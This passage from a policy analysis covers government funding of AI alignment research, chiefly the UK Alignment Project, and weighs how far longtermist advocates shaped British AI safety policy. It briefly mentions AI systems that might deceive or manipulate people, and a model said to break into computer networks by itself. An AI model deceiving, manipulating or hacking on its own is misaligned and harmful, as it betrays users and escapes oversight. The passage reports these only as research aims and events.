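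The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, is the clearest case of a government doing what Ord recommended on alignment research. It began with just over £15 million from a group of public and private partners. AISI offered researchers up to £1 million each, computing resources from Amazon and Anthropic, and advice from its alignment team. Private investors could also back projects with commercial uses.

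UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants in February 2026. By then, new partners had raised total funding to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other partners included Microsoft, the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, ARIA and several private foundations.

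Three of the projects give an idea of the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information. One of their questions is what happens when designers choose what an AI remembers and what it forgets, a choice they don't have with people.
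- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying the procedure that adjusts a model's internal values during training. Current procedures can settle on any of many solutions, and it is hard to predict which. Silverstein helped develop one that follows a known probability distribution, and they want to know whether it could steer training away from misaligned solutions.

None of these is a test of a finished product. The grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge whether they will make any model safer.

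The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) promised a second round that summer, but it didn't happen. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Canada, Europe and Asia

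The research organisation CIFAR runs a public research programme within Canada's safety institute. The programme is funding four Canadian researchers through the Alignment Project, two of them at the Alberta institute Amii (2026). This lets a small institute use AISI's selection process and choose from a much larger pool of applicants.

The European Union has funded a good deal of research on "trustworthy" AI, including ELSA, a network on secure and safe AI led by the German research centre CISPA. ELSA started in 2022 and studies robustness, privacy and human oversight. Singapore's S$50 million for its Digital Trust Centre also funds safety as one purpose among several. These programmes probably include some work that Ord would have welcomed, but their budgets don't show how much, so comparing the published sums would exaggerate what governments spend on alignment.

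### Public supercomputers

*Future Proof*, a 2021 report by Ord and colleagues, recommended spending about £35 million a year to give researchers access to computing. The government later spent much more. The AI Research Resource began with £300 million, of which £225 million went to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that has 5,448 specialised Nvidia chips and came into full operation in July 2025. If the equipment bought with the first £300 million lasts five years, it will have cost £60 million a year, before electricity and staff.

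In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped a £500 million expansion of the network that its predecessor had promised. Five months later it promised to increase the network's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

Safety researchers get only part of Isambard-AI's capacity. AISI has priority access, but scientists also use it for medicine, climate research and other subjects. There appears to be no published figure for safety's share. If that share were a tenth, safety researchers would have the equivalent of about 545 chips, at a cost of £6 million a year.

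Even the whole machine is small by the standards of the leading companies. xAI had about 200,000 chips at its Memphis site by mid-2025, more than 35 times as many. Public researchers therefore can't train models as capable as the companies' best. They can still run many useful experiments on smaller or openly released models, and a lot of alignment theory doesn't require large training runs.

### Public and private spending compared

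No government publishes a total for alignment research, so any figure depends on what is counted. The table gives a narrow and a broad estimate for the financial year 2025/26, converted at $1.34 to the pound.

| Item | Low | High | Basis of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project | $10m | $29m | Low: half the £15m launch fund. High: all £27m except OpenAI's share |
| AISI's own alignment and control work | $0 | $29m | High: a third of its £66m budget |
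| Safeguarded AI | $0 | $20m | High: £59m spread over four years |
| Canada's safety institute | $0 | $7m | High: a fifth of its five-year budget |
| NSF's 2024 awards | $0 | $2m | High: the $5.9m public share, spread over three years |
| **Total** | **$10m** | **$87m** | |

The low figure certainly understates what governments did, because it leaves out AISI's own alignment researchers. It also relies on an assumption that half the launch fund was public, because the partners have not published a full breakdown. The high figure includes contributions from private partners other than OpenAI and counts some public money twice, such as Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project. The one-third share of AISI's budget is a guess. Neither figure includes supercomputers, the European programmes or ordinary university funding.

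In 2020 Ord estimated that total spending on reducing risk from AI was $10 million to $50 million. Public spending on alignment alone is now at least $10 million, and on the broad definition it is well above $50 million.

Philanthropic spending has grown faster than public spending. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people and starting organisations. The high figure for public spending is a quarter of the 2025 total.

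The low public figure counts a much narrower kind of work than the $351 million, so comparing the two would be unfair. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* found that Open Philanthropy, as the foundation was then called, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder. If this work received the same share of the foundation's funding in 2025, it got about $25 million, and the low public figure is two fifths of that. On either definition, governments spent substantially less than this one donor.

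That changed in 2026, when Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion and AISI did not hold its second round. Even if governments spent the high figure again, it would be less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit.

These sums are tiny compared with what the companies spend. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on data centres, servers and other long-lived assets in 2025. The high figure for public alignment research is less than a thousandth of that, and the low figure is about a nine-thousandth. Much of Alphabet's equipment runs search, advertising and cloud services, so not all of this money went towards building more capable AI. But even if only a tenth did, that would still be about a hundred times the high figure.

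### Whether public grants are too slow or too small

When AISI launched the Alignment Project, the forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* said that £15 million "doesn't seem huge" and was presumably less than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year. Philanthropists have since made much larger single grants. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding, although $52 million of it depends on how hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs.

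Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant process took six weeks from the first conversation, while AISI took about seven months from launching the Alignment Project to announcing its first grants. Resolution's staff argue that companies could build superintelligent AI within the next few years, so research "at academic speed" may come too late. They plan to use AI systems for part of the theoretical work.

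Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, also doubts that governments will move as fast as philanthropists. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that state safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Irving's departure is consistent with this. Berger has an interest in promoting philanthropy, but he sees it partly as a way to train experts who could later work for regulators.

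Some of the delay in public grants has a purpose. AISI had to compare hundreds of proposals from people it mostly did not know, and outside experts reviewed the shortlist. Coefficient Giving can move faster partly because a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. That works well if those people have good judgement, but a field with one dominant donor is likely to neglect whatever that donor undervalues.

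The size of the Alignment Project is harder to defend. AISI turned down 41 shortlisted applicants. Funding them all at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million, less than a third of AISI's annual budget. Some presumably had serious weaknesses, but AISI could have used a second round to test whether the rest were worth supporting. A second round would also have shown universities that the money was likely to continue, which academics need to know when deciding whether to move into a new field or take on a doctoral student for several years.

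Supporters of public grants argue that they attract academics who would not otherwise work on alignment. The first round included economists and physicists, which is some evidence for this, but philanthropists can attract such academics too. Coefficient Giving gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

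The argument from independence is better. A company's own researchers may hesitate to conclude that its next model is unsafe to build, and the company can stop them from publishing if they do. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, accepted part of this argument when the company joined the Alignment Project. She said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

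However, the Alignment Project is not fully independent of AI companies. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also partners. Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, is one of the project's advisers. AISI runs the selection, so the companies have less influence over grant recipients than over their own staff, but a researcher hoping for another grant might still hesitate to criticise a sponsor.

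Philanthropy may soon have the same problem on a larger scale. Resolution's staff expect much of the next wave of donations to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who get rich from Anthropic's IPO. Those donors could lose money if alignment researchers concluded that the companies should stop building more capable models. Government funding involves much less of this conflict of interest, provided governments don't ask the companies to help pay.

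## How far longtermist advocates brought this about

Longtermist organisations supplied some of the people, tests and vocabulary that the British government used after it took up AI safety in 2023. The evidence that they persuaded ministers to take it up is much weaker. ChatGPT, the warnings of leading scientists and lobbying by AI companies were more immediate influences on the decision, and politicians had voiced some of the ideas behind the decision before *The Precipice* came out.

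No scholarly study appears to have tried to explain why AI safety rose up the British political agenda when it did. The closest is the history by Ritchie and colleagues, which puts speeches, official papers and press reports in chronological order. This shows what came first but doesn't test one cause against another. Anderljung, one of the three authors, had also contributed to *Future Proof*, so he was describing events in which he had some part. The other evidence consists of careers, grants and documents, and much of it comes from organisations that raise money partly on their reputation for influence.

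### Where the contributors to *Future Proof* went

Ord and colleagues named four specialists who had contributed to their chapters on AI and research.

| Contributor | Post in June 2021 | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Policy adviser at OpenAI and CLTR board member | At the British institute from October 2023, its chief technology officer by May 2024, later also the prime minister's adviser on AI |
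| Jess Whittlestone | Researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Head of AI policy at CLTR |
| Markus Anderljung | Project manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI | Still at the Centre in 2025 |
| Haydn Belfield | Researcher at the Cambridge centre | No publicly known government post |

Leung's career is the best-documented link between the advocates and the government. She sat on the board of the institute that published *Future Proof* when she contributed to it. But AISI dates her arrival to October 2023, after Sunak had turned the Taskforce to safety and announced the summit, so her work there does not explain why AISI exists. She has probably had a good deal of influence over what it tests.

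CLTR hired Whittlestone much earlier, announcing in December 2021 that she would be one of its first two employees beyond the founders, according to a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki. This gave CLTR a full-time specialist in AI policy almost a year before ChatGPT was released.

Other people later moved between longtermist organisations and government. Shahar Avin, whom Ord and colleagues thanked for his help with *Future Proof*, went on to lead AISI's first grant programme. Tom Barnes, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity, spent part of 2024 on secondment to the British government as an expert on AI policy. He came away thinking that governments were not prepared for the dangers of advanced AI, according to Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, which suggests that he did not find longtermists running the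 policy.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also trains people for this work. A record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship in 2025, and GovAI reports that alumni of its programmes went that year to AISI, the US Senate and Google DeepMind. Some of AISI's early partners came from the same community. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists nine partners, three of which (ARC Evals, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety) were non-profits that worked mainly on AI safety.

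Longtermists probably had influence inside the institute. But the institute's hiring doesn't show that they persuaded the government to test frontier models, because a government that had decided to do so for its own reasons would have hired many of the same people. Private donors had paid for most of the field before 2020, so much of the relevant experience outside AI companies was in organisations that longtermists had funded.

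### The advisers closest to Sunak

Ian Hogarth came to AI safety as an investor in more than 50 AI companies. Conversations with the people building them left him "quite uncomfortable", he said in TIME's *Ian Hogarth*. In an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, he warned that the race towards "God-like" AI could, in the worst case, destroy humanity.

Hogarth did read the safety researchers. The safety section of one of his annual reports on AI cited between ten and fifteen posts from LessWrong, an online forum where many of them publish. When he became chair of the Taskforce, he wrote that it had "£100m to spend on AI safety" and asked safety researchers to get in touch. A member of the effective altruism movement's forum passed the request on in *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, and introduced Hogarth as someone who "seems to take X-risks from AI seriously". This wording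 suggests that the member did not see him as a colleague.

Matt Clifford, who organised the summit for Sunak, was also an investor who had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which backs people who want to start technology companies. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* he recalled that the risks people raised with him in China before the summit were extremely similar to those in a post on the effective altruism forum. At the Beijing Academy of AI, for example, his hosts talked about AI systems that could replicate themselves. Clifford said he didn't know enough of the history to tell "how much of that is causal". His uncertainty is a reason for outsiders to be careful about inferring influence from a shared list of risks.

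ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* reports that some critics thought Clifford had too much power for an unelected adviser and focused too much on AI safety. But in January 2025, when the government was promising faster approval of data centres, he became adviser to the next prime minister on AI opportunities, a job that was mostly about growth.

Henry de Zoete had been a ministerial adviser and had started a company that found households cheaper energy before he advised Sunak on AI. Less is publicly known about how he became interested in AI's risks.

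None of the three appears to have called himself a longtermist in public. An investigation for Byline Times (2023) reported that the Taskforce's staff included effective altruists, but the Taskforce recruited most of its staff after Sunak had settled its purpose. The label may not matter much, because Hogarth was worried about a disaster that could kill people now alive, and someone can want to prevent that without being a longtermist.

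### What the donors paid for

By June 2022 CLTR had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $100,000 from a fund that supports the effective altruism movement. This money came early enough to have mattered in 2023.

The largest known grant to CLTR came in August 2024, nine months after the Bletchley summit. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records an award of £4 million over three years, with an offer to match up to £3 million from other donors. The grant came too late to help CLTR gain its standing in Whitehall, though it may well have helped CLTR keep it.

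Open Philanthropy's other grants were broader. It gave $636,000 over two years to the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank close to the Labour Party, for papers, round tables and briefings on AI governance. It also gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI policy, and £686,000 to a fellowship programme at Pivotal Research. It has financed fellowships, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, that place technical experts in congressional offices and federal agencies. A fellow can explain a subject to a senator who has no specialist on staff. Establishing what changed would take testimony from the offices, because the grant records show only what Open Philanthropy hoped for.

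Donors can also accept much weaker evidence than a historian needs. If CLTR's work raised the chance of Britain spending £100 million on AI safety by five percentage points, the expected gain would be £5 million, about twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CLTR by mid-2022. A donor could reasonably call that a success, even though CLTR would have made no difference in 95 cases out of 100.

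More recent grants suggest that the advocates do not feel secure. In the first half of 2026 Founders Pledge gave CLTR $100,000 for opinion polls and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) says it did so because political support had weakened and what had taken years to build "could be dismantled quickly". Founders Pledge also gave the non-profit FAR.AI $500,000 for tests of whether models manipulate people, which FAR.AI was developing for the EU's AI Office. The Office had the legal mandate but lacked the capacity. Private donors were paying for work that a public regulator needed, which gives them some influence over how it does its job, but the European Union had given it that job in a law first proposed in 2021.

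### Words and designs

The sentence that *Future Proof* shares with the UN's 2021 report is still the strongest link between a text by advocates and an official one. The links from 2023 are weaker but concern more important matters.

The government's use of the word "frontier" may be one example of the advocates' influence. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published in July 2023, argued for rules that would apply only to the few models capable enough to threaten public safety. Its co-authors included Anderljung, Leung and Whittlestone, three of the four specialists who had contributed to *Future Proof*. That same month OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed the Frontier Model Forum, and in September the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ritchie and colleagues say the term caught on because it was useful. Ministers could have picked it up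 from the paper or from the companies, some of whose staff had helped to write the paper.

The other link concerns testing. GovAI's page on Jess Whittlestone also lists her as a co-author of *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which came out in May 2023, the same week Sunak met the heads of the three AI companies. Anderljung and Leung were co-authors too. The paper recommended that developers test whether a model had dangerous abilities, and whether it tended to use them, before deciding to release it. That fairly describes the Taskforce's later work. Two other co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, then joined the Taskforce's advisory board.

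This paper is better evidence of influence on British policy than *Future Proof*, which did not propose a safety institute, a summit or government testing of companies' models before release. But staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also helped write the paper. By 2023 the advocates and the companies' policy teams overlapped so much that it is often impossible to credit one group without the other.

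The case for the advocates' influence is weaker on computing. CLTR followed up the proposal in *Future Proof* with evidence to the government's Future of Compute Review in August 2022, but scientists in many other fields wanted the same machines. Ritchie and colleagues say the promises that companies made in Seoul were modelled on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. CLTR was still finishing its own brief on how developers should manage risk at about that time.

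### CLTR's claims and an outside assessment

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Work* gives an unusually detailed account of one advocacy group's activities between March and May 2024. Its staff advised the technology department on regulating frontier AI and sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of long-term risks. They also commented on the interim edition of Bengio's scientific report, joined a round table with Michelle Donelan before the Seoul summit, and briefed Labour, which was about to win an election, on how the government should organise its risk management.

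This is good evidence of access, but the results were less impressive. After the government published its plans for AI regulation in February 2024, CLTR warned that there were "considerable risks to moving too slowly". Ministers of both parties heard this advice, but Britain still has no law on frontier AI. According to Ritchie and colleagues, one likely reason was fear of losing foreign investment, particularly from the United States.

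Founders Pledge says, in a profile copied in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, that the Ministry of Defence adopted "many" of CLTR's recommendations in its AI strategy and that others appeared in the 2023 biological security strategy. The supporting links for both claims lead to CLTR's own website. Founders Pledge also recommends CLTR to donors and has since given it money, so its assessment is not very independent.

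The number of recommendations adopted is also weak evidence of influence, because an organisation that makes dozens of sensible suggestions to a department already writing a strategy will see some of them in the result anyway. To show influence, CLTR would need to identify something that officials had not planned to do, or had planned to do differently, before they read its advice. Admirers of *Future Proof* cite the passage on artificial general intelligence in the 2021 *National AI Strategy* as an example, but nobody has published the drafts that would show whether the advice changed it.

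### What politicians said before the book

Almost two years before *The Precipice* was published, the House of Lords committee suggested holding a global summit in London by the end of 2019. It wanted Britain to find a realistic role in AI by bringing other countries together. Ritchie and colleagues point out that when the heads of three AI companies urged Sunak in May 2023 to lead a summit, the idea was already five years old.

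But the Lords wanted governments to discuss the ethical use of AI, and their report set superintelligence aside. If Sunak had carried out their proposal, the summit would have been about bias, data and jobs. The 2018 report shows that Britain didn't need longtermists to come up with the idea of hosting a summit, but it doesn't explain why the Bletchley summit was about catastrophic risks.

Boris Johnson, by contrast, did mention extreme danger in his speech to the United Nations in September 2019, six months before *The Precipice* came out. He asked whether new technologies would be "friends or foes" and joked about terminators. The joke could have come from films alone, and more serious warnings were also easy to find by then. Stephen Hawking had said in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and Nick Bostrom, Ord's colleague at Oxford, had published *Superintelligence* the same year.

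The speech is therefore strong evidence that Downing Street did not first learn of AI risk from the book. It is weaker evidence that longtermists played no part, because Bostrom helped found their field and Ord was advising the Prime Minister's Office before his book appeared.

### Ord's own account

In February 2024 Ord told an effective altruism conference how AI had become a subject for governments, and he gave almost all the credit to events outside the movement. His account began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. He took this as a sign that Washington was serious about controlling access to the computing power behind AI. He also mentioned ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users. He then cited warnings from Hinton and Bengio, followed by one from The Elders, a group of former world leaders, that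 AI without proper global regulation "poses an existential threat to humanity".

Ord called the change "an amazing shift" for just 16 months. His only claim for his book was that a prime minister had quoted it. He had an incentive to claim more, and his audience would have enjoyed hearing it, so his account deserves some weight. But like the history by Ritchie and colleagues, it only lists events in order. He did not try to work out what would have happened without the organisations his listeners had built.

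Some of the events on his list were also connected to longtermists. The US government had many reasons of its own for the chip controls, above all its rivalry with China, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, had studied such controls. Non-profits concerned with existential risk organised both the statement on extinction and the letter calling for a pause. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge centre where Whittlestone and Belfield had worked, signed the letter.

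Ord was even more modest about the effect on safety itself. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "somewhat random aspects" of the technology, such as language models learning from human writing, had affected people's safety from AI more than deliberate attempts to steer it. On that view, advocates could have greatly influenced policy but had little effect on the danger. Ord couldn't say whether the risk was now above or below his earlier estimate of one in ten.

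### The rival explanations

The funding probably would not have happened without ChatGPT. The same advocates had made much the same case in 2021 and 2022 with little effect, and in July 2022 the government was still telling regulators not to concentrate on hypothetical risks. By early 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, and ministers could see how fast the technology was advancing.

Although new models such as ChatGPT explain why governments wanted to do something about AI in 2023, they don't explain why Britain chose to focus on catastrophic risk. People in France, Japan and Canada could use ChatGPT too, but none of their governments announced a comparable safety team in the first half of that year. In April, British ministers were still putting AI adoption first.

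The scientists' warnings fit that choice better, because they were about catastrophe and came in the few weeks when the Taskforce's purpose changed. In a parliamentary debate on data protection, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. Hinton mattered especially because nobody could easily dismiss him as an outsider or, once he had left Google, accuse him of promoting a product. The advocates contributed by collecting his signature and hundreds of others under a one-sentence statement short enough for a busy minister to read.

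The companies had the most direct access. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak had extensive connections in Silicon Valley, and the three executives who met him in May argued for the kind of summit he announced two weeks later. No advocate's paper is so closely connected to a decision. The result also suited the companies, which got an international meeting, a friendly testing body and no binding rules. But they can't have been indifferent to the longtermists' arguments, since Ord was already advising DeepMind in 2020.

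Brexit gave British governments a reason to look for a role in AI. In July 2021 Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for technology, wrote that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". Michelle Donelan made the same connection in the 2023 white paper, writing that she wanted Britain to be an "AI superpower". Growth was weak, and business investment had stagnated. These ambitions could have led to a summit on almost any aspect of AI, and for several years they had led to policies that favoured industry. Safety was a good choice in 2023 because no other country had claimed it. Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

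Sunak's wish for a legacy is the hardest of these motives to document. His party was far behind in the polls and faced an election by January 2025. A summit suited him because he could hold one within five months, whereas a law might take years and annoy the companies. But a summit on jobs or medicine would have served that motive just as well.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for the government to evaluate frontier models' cyber abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. Longtermists had very little standing with his administration, whose officials had removed the word "safety" from the name of the American institute. A much likelier cause is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could break into computer networks by itself. The researcher who described this for Founders Pledge, which funds advocacy, concluded that "sufficiently capable models force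 a government response whatever the politics". If this is right, governments would eventually have tested frontier models without any longtermists, and the advocates could change only how soon governments started and how well they did it.

### Whether the advocates had prepared the ground

A middle position is that advocates couldn't put AI safety on the agenda, but had people and proposals ready when something else did. The American political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in the 1980s, after years of interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that experts often develop solutions long before politicians want them. When a crisis or a change of government draws attention to a problem, someone with a finished proposal can get it adopted during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window.

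The dates fit quite well with advocates having had an influence. CLTR published proposals on AI in September 2022 and gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on governing AI on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT came out. GovAI's staff had been working on the subject for nearly a decade, and its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* calls 2023 a moment "for which we have been preparing for years". ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Without that work, the Taskforce would have had to invent its methods in the five months before the summit.

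The government did not adopt many of the detailed proposals in *Future Proof*, including the Chief Risk Officer, and the most important things it did in 2023 were not in the report. Most of the useful help came from people who understood the subject and could write a new proposal in a few weeks.

The advocates got a summit, a testing team and, in 2025, a fund for alignment research, but not binding rules. The first three were cheap and made Britain look like a leader, while binding rules might have cost the country investment. This suggests that the advocates could influence how the government did something it already wanted to do, but had little power to make it accept a real sacrifice.

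On present evidence, the advocates probably had a large effect on how Britain tested AI models, and some effect on ministers' decision to put catastrophic risks ahead of bias and jobs. They probably had very little effect on the £100 million, since ministers had announced it for other reasons. Their influence on other countries came mostly through Britain's example.

Better evidence may exist in Whitehall's records of the seven weeks between 24 April and 12 June 2023, when the Taskforce's purpose changed. The middle position would be much stronger if officials were circulating papers from GovAI or CLTR in those weeks, or asking staff at either organisation to draft plans. It would be hard to defend if the plan for testing came from the companies or from GCHQ, or if Sunak had settled on safety before his officials consulted any of the advocates. British government records normally become public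 after 20 years, so historians may have to wait until about 2043 for the full file.

In the meantime, researchers could collect every recommendation on AI that outside groups made to the British government in 2021 and 2022, including those from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the technology industry. People who don't know where each one came from could then judge which ones the government adopted. If it adopted CLTR's no more often than the others after ChatGPT's release, CLTR's preparation probably made little difference. Researchers could also interview the people who were there, as Kingdon did. Nitarshan Rajkumar, for example, was advising Donelan on AI policy when the change took place.

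## Objections to longtermist influence and the political reaction

Longtermist advocates probably shaped how Britain tested AI models. Critics were objecting to their influence before the Bletchley summit opened. Some thought the government's advisers had too many ties to one another and to AI companies. Others thought ministers were neglecting people AI was already harming, or were helping the largest companies fend off rivals and regulators. In 2026 the Trump administration joined the dispute and attacked effective altruism by name.

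### The Taskforce's advisers

In October 2023 The Citizens, a British investigative journalism non-profit, examined the careers and funding of four people connected with the Taskforce. Byline Times published the findings in *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

| Person | What the investigators documented | What they only suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Two founders of DeepMind had invested in the company he co-founded | That this affected his appointment or his advice |
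| Yoshua Bengio | Google had promised his institute in Montreal $10m in three grants since 2016 | That the money made him a poor choice |
| Paul Christiano | He had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and his research centre became a partner of the Taskforce | That he might still have a financial interest in OpenAI |
| David Krueger | He had received about $2.3m from effective altruist funders | That the government had passed over people with a different outlook |

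Christiano's position raises the most serious questions. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had co-founded. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, then worked with the Taskforce while Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board.

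The investigators did not show that Christiano helped to choose his own centre, and hardly anyone else outside the companies had tested frontier models by then. But the technology department did not respond when the investigators asked whether Christiano still had a stake in OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had been more forthcoming and published a disclosure of relationships on its website, which the investigators' briefing links to.

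The other ties are weaker evidence of a conflict. Google's money went to Bengio's institute, and he had signed the March 2023 letter asking companies such as Google to pause their largest training runs. Byline Times reported that Krueger had "personally received" his $2.3 million, though research grants normally pay for students and equipment as well as salaries.

The Citizens called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest" but did not identify any decision that a company or donor had changed. Politico had already raised concerns about Christiano's centre and about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's plans. These reports established that the advisers came from a small, closely connected group, but not that the group had put private interests ahead of the public's.

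A government that recruits from such a small field will hire people who know one another, but it can still publish their interests. Hogarth had to sell his holdings in AI developers. The Taskforce promised only that its other appointments would comply with the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy, and the department would not explain what that meant in practice.

### Fellows in Washington

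Politico also investigated the movement's influence in the United States that October. It found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Three senators leading the work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a plan to license AI and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

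The arrangement was legal, because a 1970 law lets non-profits cover the salaries of people on loan to the government. Even at $200,000 each, fifteen fellows would cost $3 million a year, while five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. But spending is a poor measure of influence here, because a fellow may draft the bill in an office where a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting.

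Senator Young's fellow is the most relevant to public spending, because Young helped lead the effort to get the American safety institute its first $10 million. The fellow may have contributed to that effort, but nobody appears to have shown it. The critics quoted by Politico mainly feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies sooner. Testing that fear would require comparing what these senators planned before their fellows arrived with what they did afterwards.

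Later reporting raised similar questions about the Biden administration. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost its entire budget. When Ben Buchanan, one of the centre's directors, joined the government, the university kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it each month, so taxpayers paid for his work. Open Philanthropy's influence came earlier, when it paid to build the centre from which the government recruited him.

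### Distant risks and present harms

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to Sunak calling the event a "missed opportunity". The trade union federation TUC and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group, organised the letter, which is quoted at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories objected to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" and described harms that were already happening, such as algorithms getting people fired and lenders profiling applicants by postcode. They also thought dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

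In September 2025, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, raised a more philosophical objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They took long-term risks seriously but thought that longtermists reasoned about them badly. They mainly objected to the use of expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability.

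Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction, and a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. The project's expected benefit is a million lives, so it would seem to do more good than almost any programme for people alive today. A small change in a guessed probability can therefore outweigh any present injustice. Müller and Spielkamp added that these probabilities are personal judgements, unlike the observed frequency of heads in coin tosses. They also thought that such calculations leave out rights, which a benefit to someone else can't simply cancel.

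They gave an example of what the method might miss. Human rights violations could weaken a democracy, which could then find it harder to cooperate with other countries, and governments that can't cooperate could fail to stop a catastrophe. They thought this path to disaster was about as plausible as misaligned AI, but said longtermists gave it much less attention because it is harder to model. They acknowledged that showing such a bias would require empirical research.

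Their criticism of guessed probabilities applies to Ord's one-in-ten estimate. The rest of their criticism applies less well to what governments did, because neither Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case nor the reasons British officials gave MPs for the new institute depended on counting trillions of future people.

The best direct evidence on whether attention to present harms fell concerns the public. In research published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and people remained more concerned about present harms overall.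 Governments might behave differently because they have limited budgets and limited time at summits, but there appears to be no comparable study of them.

British spending gives only limited support to the critics. The money the Taskforce redirected to safety came mostly from AI adoption, and the £31 million Responsible AI UK programme began in the same year. The critics' best example is the government's 2025 decision that the renamed AI Security Institute would not focus on bias. But the institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which covers present harms such as fraud and child abuse.

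Outside Britain, governments made stronger law on present harms than on catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act restricts some biometric surveillance and predictive policing, two of the practices in the letter to Sunak. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights is also binding, whereas the companies' promises about catastrophic risks were voluntary. The signatories were right that the first summit gave workers and campaigners too small a role, but the later summits in Paris and Delhi moved towards investment and adoption. Since then, efforts to address present harms and catastrophic risks have competed more with commercial ambition than with each other.

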